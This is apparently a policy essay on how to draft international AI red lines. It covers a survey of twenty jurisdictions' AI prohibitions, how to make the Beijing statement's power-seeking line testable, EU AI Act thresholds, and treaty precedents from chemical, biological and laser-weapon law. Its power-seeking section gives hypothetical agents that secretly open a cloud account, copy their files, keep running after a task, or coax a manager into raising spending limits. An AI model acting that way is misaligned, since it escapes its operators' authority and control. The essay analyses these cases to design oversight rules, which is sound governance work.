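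A drafter could combine the two by forbidding the release of any system that an ordinary user can induce to carry out an attack. Evaluators could test for that before release, with the safeguards switched on, and defenders could still use a more capable version under controlled access. But this rule would not have covered the July intrusion, so the drafter would also need to require developers to contain the agents they test.

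### What twenty jurisdictions already forbid

Schwab and colleagues concluded that national law largely could not supply the material for an international agreement on red lines, although it is the first place a drafter will look for existing practice to build on.

Their working paper covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions. These are France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia and the Pacific. The researchers call all twenty "AI middle-powers", places that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of the most advanced models. This excludes the United States and China. One of the five authors works at The Future Society, which co-organised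 the Global Call.

In June and July 2026, the researchers searched official texts for rules aimed at general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. They found 101 relevant documents, including statutes, national strategies and unpassed bills, and usually made one record for each section of a document. An AI model helped extract most of the records. The researchers checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

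A prohibition can target a capability, a use or an outcome. A capability prohibition applies to what a system can do, however it is used. A use prohibition applies to a particular application, whatever else the system can do. An outcome prohibition applies to a specified harmful result, regardless of design or intent.

The researchers decided against sorting prohibitions into uses and behaviours because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate people and companies, so almost every rule would have gone into the same group. A behaviour line such as "No AI system shall break into computer systems" is easy to understand, but a legislature will usually have to turn it into a rule about what a company must do.

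Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. About half of the use prohibitions name a way to detect a breach, compared with two fifths of the capability prohibitions. None of the 127 defines a level of capability at which it takes effect.

National rules also concentrate on a few subjects. In the EU, Brazil, the UK and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions on subjects raised in the international debate concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. The whole sample contains only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities.

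Governments have adopted more prohibitions on loss of control, although nearly three quarters of them are in documents from the United Arab Emirates. Governments have also worded them in incompatible ways. Emirati ethics principles forbid AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously. New South Wales, in Australia, limits self-replication and requires real-time off switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and under the EU's code of practice, developers commit not to proceed in certain conditions. These four approaches share no threshold or trigger.

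Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern to existing law. Governments had already forbidden child abuse material and unlawful surveillance, so they could cover the AI versions by amending rules already being enforced. They had no comparable rules about what a model can do. The researchers conclude that national practice fits poorly with an international debate "largely focused on capabilities".

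That description suits the Beijing statement better than the Global Call. Six of the Call's ten examples are use lines, and at the launch CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the campaign's red lines as internationally agreed bans on uses. The mismatch with the Call is more about subject. Its organisers reported agreement on six subjects, including weapons and cyberattacks, where national rules are scarce. Those six leave out surveillance, where the EU has eight binding prohibitions, although the Call lists mass surveillance as an example.

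The gaps are also narrower than the counts suggest, because the study excluded defence and national security and generally left out laws that don't mention AI. Someone who uses an AI agent to break into a bank's computers may well be violating an ordinary hacking law outside the dataset. The study shows that these twenty jurisdictions have almost no laws against building or releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that their governments allow the attacks themselves.

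A drafter of a red line against using AI for surveillance or manipulation can start from wording that national legislators have already accepted, but will still need to take care over whether the ban is conditional or absolute. About 90 per cent of the EU's prohibitions are conditional (they permit the conduct in stated circumstances), while those in Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore are all absolute. An international clause in one form will not fit easily into the law of a country that uses the other.

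Absolute bans are also the least likely to include a method for detecting breaches. Of the 39 that the researchers found, 27 include none. A drafter who copies the strictest national wording may be copying a rule that nobody monitors.

Rules about testing are the most useful precedent for a capability line. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on evaluating AI, 136 in all, and eleven have a body to do it. But only six of those provisions are in binding law, and only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. A government that accepted the Beijing cyberattack line might already have an institute that can test a model, but no authority that can stop the model's release. Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments can close that gap individually, before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit. A treaty could help by requiring each party to name an authority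 that must act on test results.

Few of these jurisdictions had much reason to legislate on what a model may be able to do, because they do not host the leading developers. The lack of national rules on capabilities is therefore not a decisive argument against a red line on capabilities, but diplomats negotiating one will have little agreed wording to draw on.

### The Athens workshop

Schwab and colleagues measured coverage using seven subjects from a workshop that The Future Society ran in London on 4 December 2025, as part of the Athens Roundtable event series. The 76 participants, from 16 countries, included people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. They identified unacceptable risks and discussed red lines for each. The red lines differ in kind as well as in subject.

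| Domain | One line that participants discussed | Object | A difficulty they raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | No deployment of systems with "superhuman persuasion" | Capability | Proving that a system caused a psychological harm |
| Loss of control | No system may update itself in real time | Behaviour | Self-improvement is gradual, so any cut-off looks arbitrary |
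| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | No answers that help malicious actors develop weapons | Behaviour | Rivalry between major powers leaves little room for new treaties |
| Cyber-offensive capabilities | No deployment of models capable of covert coded communication | Capability | None specific to this domain |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | No executive control of power, water or large financial systems | Use | Governments may fear the cost of adopting AI slowly |
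| Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation | No attacks on people without meaningful human control | Use | Checking whether a human decides or merely approves |
| Human rights and justice | No AI decisions on criminal sentences | Use | Companies may cite trade secrets to avoid explaining a decision |

The Future Society cautions that the lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". They are ideas that came up and "gathered notable support". The discussion took place under a rule against attributing remarks, so a government reading the report can't tell whether officials, companies or campaigners backed a line. The number of domains also varies, since an annex lists children's safety separately, for a total of eight.

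In the cyber domain, participants named autonomous attack planning as an unacceptable risk, but none of the lines listed forbids an attack. They restrict covert communication between AI systems and access to sensitive data and infrastructure, so they do not give drafters a better version of the Beijing line on cyberattacks.

### A long list or a short one

Each subject on a list gives another group a reason to sign, which may help explain why such a wide range of people signed the Global Call. A children's charity or a privacy campaigner would have had much less reason to join if the list had covered only weapons and cyberattacks.

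Each extra line also gives governments another reason to object. Suppose that each line has an 80 per cent chance of meeting no objection, and that objections to different lines are unrelated. A list of two lines then has a 0.8², or 64 per cent, chance of getting through intact. For a list of ten, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Agreement is easier in real negotiations, because a government may accept a line it dislikes in exchange for one it wants, and a longer list gives governments more to trade. But consensus on ten lines still requires every government to tolerate all ten.

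The scientists' dialogues have moved towards a shorter list. The Beijing statement had five red lines, whereas the London declaration, as Tsinghua University describes it, concentrates on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Governments that disagree about surveillance or military AI can still agree that they don't want criminals to have cyber or biological weapons. But a short list doesn't guarantee agreement, because governments can disagree about the scope of even a single ban, as they did over the UN's declaration on human cloning.

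The World Economic Forum proposes three tests that would help shorten a list of red lines. The forbidden behaviour should be clear and obviously unacceptable, and the limit should apply in the same way everywhere. The Forum admits that several of its own nine examples fall short. Countries define defamation differently and protect different groups from discrimination, so neither limit would be universal. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is obviously unacceptable but hard to define, because its value depends on what the user already knows.

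A short list chosen in this way would probably omit surveillance, which is the subject of much of the binding law and the area where many campaigners most want protection. Governments may find it easiest to agree on the most likely subjects, biological weapons and cyberattacks, but prohibitions on these are not the easiest to draft. They are among the subjects with the fewest national AI prohibitions to copy, although a treaty does cover biological weapons.

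A government might also assume that anything left off the list is permitted. The Beijing signatories guarded against this by calling their list non-exhaustive. An international text could do the same and add that nothing in it weakens stricter national rules.

A long list suits a petition, whose signatories need not accept the wording of each example. An operative text would do better to begin with two or three red lines, each stating whether it forbids a use, a behaviour or a capability, and a procedure for adding others. Red lines on the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation could go in a separate text that draws on existing national bans, so that a dispute about policing does not delay a rule on biological weapons. Campaigners for the omitted subjects would have to trust that these will be added later, and some would probably withdraw their support.

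## Wording that can be tested, and where the technical detail goes

A rule is operational when an official or evaluator can decide from evidence whether a case is a breach, and aspirational when it states a goal without a test. British drink-driving law was vague until 1967. A prosecutor had to prove that drink had made a driver unfit to control a car, which often depended on the impression of a police officer or doctor. The Road Safety Act 1967 made the law operational by making it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood.

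The newer offence has five parts: a defined object (a person in charge of a motor vehicle), an observable event (driving on a road), a measure (alcohol in the blood), a level (80 milligrams) and an assessor (the police, with a laboratory to analyse the sample). An AI red line needs the same five parts before anyone can enforce it.

### "Unduly increase its power and influence"

The power-seeking line in the Beijing statement is only partly testable. The signatories wrote that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". As in the cyberattack line, "AI system" could mean a model or a product. Actions are observable, since a log will record that an agent opened an account or sent a message. But the word "to" makes their purpose matter. Read strictly, the line covers an agent that tries to gain power and fails, but not one that gains a great deal by accident.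 An evaluator would have to infer the purpose from the system's written reasoning or from a pattern of behaviour.

"Power and influence" has no unit of measurement. Power could mean money, computing capacity or permission to alter files. Influence could mean the number of people who act on the system's advice, but by that measure a popular chatbot gains influence whenever it answers a question well. A developer could also argue that, because of the "and", a system crosses the red line only if it increases both.

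"Unduly" implies that some increases are acceptable but doesn't specify which ones. It could mean more than the task requires, more than the operator allowed or more than the public would tolerate. Suppose an IT manager gives an agent full administrator rights for a job that needs access to one folder. That is far more than the task requires, but the manager allowed it, and the public has no settled view on such permissions. Two competent evaluators could agree on all the facts and still reach opposite verdicts on whether the increase was undue.

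*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's policy site, uses this line as its example of one that is hard to define. Its unclear cases include a persuasive answer to a prompt, and an attempt to get more computing power or faster access to information for a harmless goal the user has set.

### Narrowing the gap

The article's remedy is to identify one definitely acceptable case and one definitely unacceptable case, then use analysis and case studies to shrink the grey area between them until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Policymakers, regulators and experts draw the boundaries, and the burden of proof passes to developers only after that.

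To apply the method to power-seeking, drafters might begin with an agent that has to summarise 1,000 documents. In the acceptable case, it uses the two processors its operator assigned and releases them when it finishes. In the unacceptable case, it uses the operator's payment card to open a secret cloud account, copies its files there and keeps running after the job ends.

A drafter can then test the cases in between. If the agent asks for four more processors and later gives them back, few people would object. If it rents them without asking but stays within the operator's budget, most would still accept it. If it keeps them after finishing the summaries, it has gone further than the operator intended, even though the cost is small. And if it grants itself access to the company's payroll because the payroll might be useful, it has clearly gone too far.

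These verdicts depend on whether a person with authority allowed the increase in power and whether the agent gave it up afterwards, and hardly at all on the amount. "Unduly" could therefore become "beyond what the operator has authorised for the task", which an evaluator can check against a written instruction. A smaller grey area remains, because an operator may tell an agent to do "whatever it takes". The drafter could address this by requiring the authorisation to name the resource and set a limit.

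The OECD article offers a different substitute. Power-seeking might mean an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This has real advantages over the Beijing wording. It removes the question of purpose, and it suggests a measurement, since an evaluator could give the system the same 100 tasks before and after the action and compare the scores. But it performs poorly on ordinary work:

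- **Installing software.** A user asks a coding agent to analyse a large data set, and the agent installs a statistics package. It can now do many jobs that it could not do before, so it breaches the definition by following instructions.
- **Keeping notes.** A sales assistant stores each customer's preferences so that it doesn't have to ask again. After a year it is much better at its job, which is what the company paid for. The definition counts this as power-seeking too.
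- **Raising a spending limit.** A purchasing agent may approve orders up to £500. Every month it persuades a busy manager to raise the limit by 10 per cent. No single increase is substantial, but after 20 months the limit is 500 × 1.1²⁰, or about £3,360. The definition looks at one action at a time and misses the whole climb.

The definition is too broad for the first two tasks because it ignores authorisation, and too narrow for the third because it has no cumulative measure. The article proposes this definition only tentatively and suggests a list of special cases as an alternative. A list would handle software and notes easily, but it would need constant additions.

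A drafter could combine the before-and-after idea with the authorisation test:

> A developer shall not release an AI agent that, in the tests in Annex A, obtains or keeps money, computing resources or access rights beyond those its operator has authorised for the task. The authority named in Annex B shall count increases over the whole test and apply the pass mark in Annex A.

| Part | Beijing wording | OECD substitute | Redraft |
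|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI system | The AI system | An AI agent that a developer wants to release |
| Event | Actions taken to increase power | An action that makes the system more capable | Obtaining or keeping resources in a test |
| Measure | "Power and influence" | Capability to achieve future goals | Money, computing resources and access rights beyond the authorised limit |
| Level | "Unduly" | "Substantially greater" | The pass mark in Annex A |
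| Assessor | None | None | The authority named in Annex B |

The redraft is narrower than the original. It omits influence over people almost entirely, because nobody has a good measure of it, so an agent that quietly made a minister dependent on its advice would comply. The redraft would also allow reckless actions if an operator authorised them. The signatories in Beijing might well feel that the drafter had kept only the easier part of their red line.

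### How many tests are enough?

A test can't use "never" as its pass mark, because no number of trials can show that a breach will never happen. An evaluator who runs 300 trials and sees no breach can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 100, because a system that breached in 1 per cent of trials would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a breach. A testable version of "under any circumstances" therefore has to specify a rate, a level of confidence and a set of circumstances.

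The OECD article holds that statistical bounds of this kind are not enough for language models. Random trials estimate how often a system fails under typical use, but attackers search for an instruction that defeats its safeguards, so developers need to ensure safe behaviour for essentially all inputs. The article also says regulators should not limit their demands to what developers can already prove. Nuclear regulators, for example, set the permitted probability of failure before an operator knows how to design a plant that meets it.

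The annex should require tests that include people trying to make the agent misbehave, and it should base the pass mark on how much harm the public can tolerate. But a government that sets a standard no existing model can meet has banned them all, and should expect developers to say so.

The World Economic Forum's criteria of clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality are useful for checking the redraft. It is clearer than the Beijing wording because an evaluator can measure what it forbids. The secret cloud account is probably unacceptable enough to qualify, but an agent keeping two processors overnight is not, so the annex needs a minimum size. The Forum uses universality to mean that a line should hold over time as well as in every country.

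The reference to time is a problem because clarity usually requires numbers, and numbers about AI go out of date quickly. A government can hardly promise that a pass mark written for this year's agents will still be right in ten years. The Forum adds that a simple output filter shouldn't be enough to comply with a useful red line, but which red lines meet that test will also change as filters improve.

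### What AI researchers think of precise lines

Precise wording has a drawback even on the day a rule takes effect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits. The interviewers asked whether there were any red lines for automated AI research that nobody should cross, or that should provoke a large response.

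Nineteen participants gave an answer clear enough to classify, and they split between favouring red lines, opposing them and being unsure. The 19 were six current and three former company researchers, five academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and both non-profit researchers. The doubts came from more than one group, since the critics whom the paper quotes by affiliation include current and former company researchers and both people from non-profits.

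The interviewees had three main worries, and the one that matters most for a drafter is about specification. A forecasting researcher told the interviewers that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger. Here the danger was an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems in a cycle that no longer needs people. A benchmark score is easy to check but is not the same thing as that cycle.

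Participants also doubted that anyone could verify and enforce a line. One company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and another participant pointed out that even a compiler optimisation, a routine change that makes a program run faster, could blur the meaning of self-improvement. Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Participants also worried that a line could be drawn too early and block beneficial work, or too late to be useful when people needed it. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is an argument both for and against fixed rules.

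Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, restates the specification problem as a trade-off in which a more precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain risk less well. In his example, interviewees had suggested milestones that would show AI research was close to running itself, including top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since passed some of them. A government that had drawn its red line at the Olympiad would have had to respond to a contest result while researchers were still arguing about how close runaway self-improvement was.

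The study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many hold them. The interviewers invited 182 researchers and 25 took part, ten of whom they found through their own networks or other participants' recommendations. A single author devised the codes for the interviews, and an AI model sorted the answers that appear in the charts. Participants heard a red line defined as a limit that "should trigger a big response" by developers or governments. That is closer to a threshold than to the absolute limits in the Beijing statement, and a question about prohibitions might have produced a different split.

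Almost all participants in Field and colleagues' study favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their AI research. Only five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds, though Field and colleagues conclude that researchers were sceptical of red lines and preferred transparency. A government can require reports and also draw a red line, and the reports would help it decide where the line should go.

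Drink-driving law again suggests an answer to the worry about drift. Some drivers are dangerous at 60 milligrams and a few are steady at 90, so the number fits the risk imperfectly. Parliament accepted this and kept the older offence of driving while unfit through drink alongside the numerical one. Most cases can be decided easily by the number, and the general offence covers a dangerous driver who is under the limit. A drafter of an AI rule can also combine a numerical limit with a general prohibition, if some authority has the power to apply the general part.

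### Leaving it vague on purpose

Diplomats have a different reason to avoid precision, since deliberately vague wording, known as constructive ambiguity, can win an agreement that exact wording would prevent. UN Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which all 15 members supported on 8 November 2002, is a well-documented case. In it, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations, offered it "a final opportunity" to comply and recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported obstruction, the Council would meet to "consider the situation".

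The members did not settle whether the Council would have to decide again before anyone could use force. China, France and Russia declared that the text excluded any "automaticity". The American ambassador agreed that it contained no automatic trigger, but added that it did not stop a state from acting to enforce earlier resolutions. Because the question was left open, each government could vote for its own reading. The compromise brought weapons inspectors back to Iraq that month after nearly four years.

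The ambiguity in Resolution 1441 became a problem when governments had to apply it. On 7 March 2003, Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised the prime minister that the wording left the position unclear and that another resolution would be the safest legal course. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded within two weeks without one. Clearer drafting might not have prevented the war, but it would at least have specified who had the authority to judge a breach and decide on the response. The Beijing power-seeking line does not specify this either.

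Campaigners can be vague with less risk, because nobody has to enforce a petition. After the Global Call launched, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its organisers, agreed with a critic that the next step was "pushing for concrete red lines" and said he had just run a workshop to prioritise them. It is sensible for a campaign to start with a general call and work out the specifics later. A government text can do the same only if it names a body to finish the definition and sets a date for doing so.

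### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers often balance stability and precision by writing laws in layers. They put the rule in the main text, which is hard to change, and the definitions, lists and numbers in an annex, guideline or code that officials can revise more quickly. The EU's AI Act uses several such layers, and its best-known prohibitions are in Article 5.

As adopted in 2024, Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans eight practices, and some need much more interpretation than others. One ban covers AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. It needs no numerical threshold because an inspector can judge whether a system breaks the ban by examining the database and finding out where the images came from.

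The ban on manipulation is much harder to apply. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Like "unduly" in the Beijing line, the words "materially", "appreciably" and "significant" leave the threshold to judgement.

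The EU, however, has assigned people to interpret those words. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the prohibitions. It approved a draft of the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and the final version followed in July. Article 5 fills a few pages, while the guidelines run to well over 100, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

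Paired examples take up much of that length. Article 5 bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in its customers but not in its employees. Software that infers a worker's mood from their typing rhythm is banned, because the rhythm is biometric data, but software that analyses only the words is not. In each pair, the Commission puts an acceptable case close to an unacceptable one, as the OECD article recommends.

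The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively. But the guidelines are likely to persuade regulators and courts, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that they are meant to make authorities in different countries apply the bans uniformly. In *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*, Evans and Nance, two lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, welcome the clarity but find that the guidelines leave some questions open. A company that guesses wrong about one of these questions risks a fine of up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

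Companies had some time to prepare, because the penalties did not apply until 2 August 2025, six months after the bans. For most of that period they had a draft of the guidance. An AI treaty could copy this sequence, although it would be better to publish the guidance before the ban starts.

The Commission can update the guidelines whenever it thinks this necessary, but it can't add a practice to Article 5 or remove one. It must review the list of practices every year and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments. Those two institutions have to pass new legislation to change the list. Even an annex may be hard to change. Annex II lists the serious crimes for which police may sometimes use live facial recognition to find suspects. The Act gives the Commission no power to alter that annex, so adding one offence takes the full legislative procedure.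 Moving detail into an annex makes it easier to change only if the law also includes a simpler procedure for amending the annex.

### A number that the Commission can change

The computing threshold in the AI Act is easier to revise. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the tokens raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

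A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Crossing the threshold is legal, but the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

The number is subject to the same drift that the interviewed researchers described. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and half that in 2027, so an equally capable model would then fall below the threshold. Article 51 therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. This gives the EU a general standard behind the number, much like the one in drink-driving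 law.

The Commission changes the threshold itself by adopting a delegated act, a measure that amends technical parts of a law within limits set by the legislators. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. The legislators can also withdraw the Commission's power to make these changes.

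Guidelines can change even faster, and they can loosen a rule as quickly as they tighten it. In April 2025 the Commission proposed 10²² operations as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose at all. In July, after a consultation, it published a threshold ten times higher, 10²³, which benefited developers of smaller models.

California's legislature has kept more control. Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year from 2027 and can recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. Officials therefore can't quietly revise the threshold, but a busy legislature could leave an outdated number in force for years.

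### Chemical schedules and ozone targets

Treaties have used layers for decades, although they differ in which layers are hard to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and their peaceful uses. These schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. The ban is wider than the schedules, because a general purpose criterion extends it to any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose. A chemical missing from the schedules is therefore still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors may not be looking for it.

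Amending the Convention's main articles requires a majority of all parties to vote in favour and none to vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. The schedules are easier to change. A state proposes a change to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, which examines it. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, it is approved. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all parties, which seeks consensus but can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. An approved change binds every party, normally after 180 days, without ratification.

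States first used this simplified procedure to change the schedules in November 2019, after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The conference added Novichok agents by consensus, and the change took effect in June 2020, still more than two years after the attack. The general ban already made any use of Novichok illegal, so the delay affected declarations and inspections more than the prohibition.

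The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, has one procedure for tightening limits on substances it already controls and another for adding new ones. The parties can adjust the timetable for reducing a controlled substance by consensus or, as a last resort, by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others present. An adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. To add a new substance, the parties must amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

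The parties often used adjustments. In 1987 they agreed to halve the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 they changed the target for developed countries to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could act quickly because expert panels reported to them regularly and because industry was finding substitutes. To cover hydrofluorocarbons, a different class of chemicals, they had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which came into force in 2019.

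| What changes | Who decides | What it takes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices banned by Article 5 of the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | New legislation | Everyone under EU law |
| The AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold | European Commission | No objection from Parliament or the Council within three to six months | Everyone under EU law |
| Guidelines on Article 5 | European Commission | Its own decision | Nobody formally |
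| Main articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention | An amendment conference | A majority of all parties, no vote against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour | All parties |
| Chemical schedules | Executive Council and all parties | No objection within 90 days, or a decision of the conference | All parties |
| Montreal reduction timetables | Meeting of the parties | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities in both groups | All parties |
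| Substances new to the Montreal Protocol | Meeting of the parties, then each state | A two-thirds vote and ratification | States that ratify |

An AI treaty could let a technical body revise test methods quickly under the chemical treaty's procedure, in which a change is approved unless somebody objects. Pass marks and computing thresholds are more political, so the Montreal Protocol's voting rule suits them better, because it prevents rich or poor countries from imposing a number on the other group. New prohibitions should require ratification. If supporters regard a limit as absolute, the drafter might also make it harder to loosen than to tighten, for example by requiring consensus to raise a permitted level but only a two-thirds vote to lower it.

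Some governments will resist any procedure that can bind them against their vote, and national courts may too. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. The case did not concern adjustments to the timetable, but the judges were troubled by the idea of an international body making American law after ratification. An AI treaty that depends on an annex that can be changed quickly would therefore need each party to pass a domestic law that accepts future changes or lets a national regulator adopt them.

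## Borrowing words from existing treaties and UN texts

Agreed language appeals to foreign ministries because they already have a position on the words and their lawyers know what follows from accepting them. In August 1948, for example, a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic and radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". A delegate who proposed "catastrophically capable systems" instead would have no such definition to rely on.

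Borrowed wording also carries over the limits of the original treaty. Negotiators chose it for particular parties, objects and inspectors, so it may have a different effect, or no effect, when applied to AI.

### Can an AI system violate a treaty?

The weapons line in the Beijing statement relies on existing treaties more than the other four do. It forbids AI systems to make actors substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, and then adds "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". The subject of "violate" could be either the system or the actors.

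On the first reading, the system itself must not violate a convention. It is legally impossible for a system to do so, because the obligations fall on states. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, begins "Each State Party to this Convention undertakes". If a cult released nerve gas in a city, its members would commit murder, and probably an offence under the national law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they would not violate the treaty.

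On the second reading, a system must not make actors better able to violate a convention. Only states can violate one, so this half of the sentence would cover help to governments, while the half about designing weapons covers help to anyone. Referring to the conventions still extends the red line, because they also apply to small quantities. A gram of ricin that an intelligence service prepares for one assassination is a banned weapon, though few people would call it a weapon of mass destruction.

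The chemical treaty has a better phrase, forbidding each party to help "anyone to engage in any activity prohibited to a State Party". This applies the list of things states may not do to everyone they might help. The equivalent clause in the biological treaty is narrower. It forbids a party to assist "any State, group of States or international organizations" in making the weapons, and covers other recipients only for transfers. A drafter worried about terrorists should therefore copy the chemical treaty's wording even when the weapon is biological.

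The Beijing line also goes further than the treaties in two ways. First, it includes the verb "design", which neither treaty uses. Both start with "develop", and neither bans research as such, so the scientists' wording would apply at an earlier stage. Second, "weapons of mass destruction" includes nuclear weapons, which neither convention covers. Five states may lawfully possess them under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none has agreed to stop designing warheads. An American or Chinese weapons laboratory that used AI to improve a warhead would cross the line as written. To get either country's signature, a drafter would probably have to limit the clause to biological and chemical weapons.

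### The general purpose criterion

Both conventions define a weapon partly by its purpose. The biological treaty bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The chemical treaty covers all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided their types and quantities fit those purposes. This technique is called the general purpose criterion. It forbids everything in a class except what serves a permitted purpose, so it also covers substances invented after the negotiations ended.

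It also won wide support. The UN General Assembly endorsed the biological treaty in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining, and the treaty came into force in 1975. The Assembly endorsed the chemical treaty in November 1992 without a vote, and it came into force in 1997.

The quantity test often lets inspectors judge a stockpile without knowing what its owner intended. Suppose a laboratory uses one gram of a toxin each year to test vaccines. A stock of two grams would plausibly be for that purpose, but ten kilograms would not, because no vaccine programme of that size could use so much.

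An AI clause could forbid any system able to help make biological weapons, except for permitted purposes such as vaccine research. But almost every general-purpose model can be justified by some peaceful use, so the exception would cover nearly all of them. Limits on quantity wouldn't help either, since a single copy of a model can serve a million people. A drafter could instead limit how widely a system is shared. The clause could then treat giving a pathogen-design tool to 40 vetted researchers as a peaceful use, but not putting it online for anyone to download.

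Another difficulty is that the criterion depends on intention. It would cover someone who trained a model on pathogen data to sell it to a militia, but probably not a developer who released a dangerous model through carelessness, which is the more likely failure in a commercial laboratory. The clause would therefore need a separate duty to test.

States can also disagree about what the permitted purposes cover. The chemical treaty allows "law enforcement including domestic riot control". In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-based aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. It took the treaty's parties until December 2021 to decide, by a vote, that using such chemicals as aerosols was inconsistent with law enforcement. An AI exemption for "defensive cybersecurity" would invite the same disagreement, since defenders and attackers use the same skills.

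### Lasers "specifically designed" to blind

The protocol on blinding lasers is narrower. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and a conference in Vienna adopted the protocol by consensus on 13 October 1995. It came into force in July 1998.

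Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. The ban covers injury to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer such weapons. Article 4 defines the injury as visual acuity of less than 20/200, measured with both eyes.

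This wording made agreement easier because armies could keep the lasers they already used to measure distances and guide bombs. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate use. A separate duty to take feasible precautions covers lasers that are not banned.

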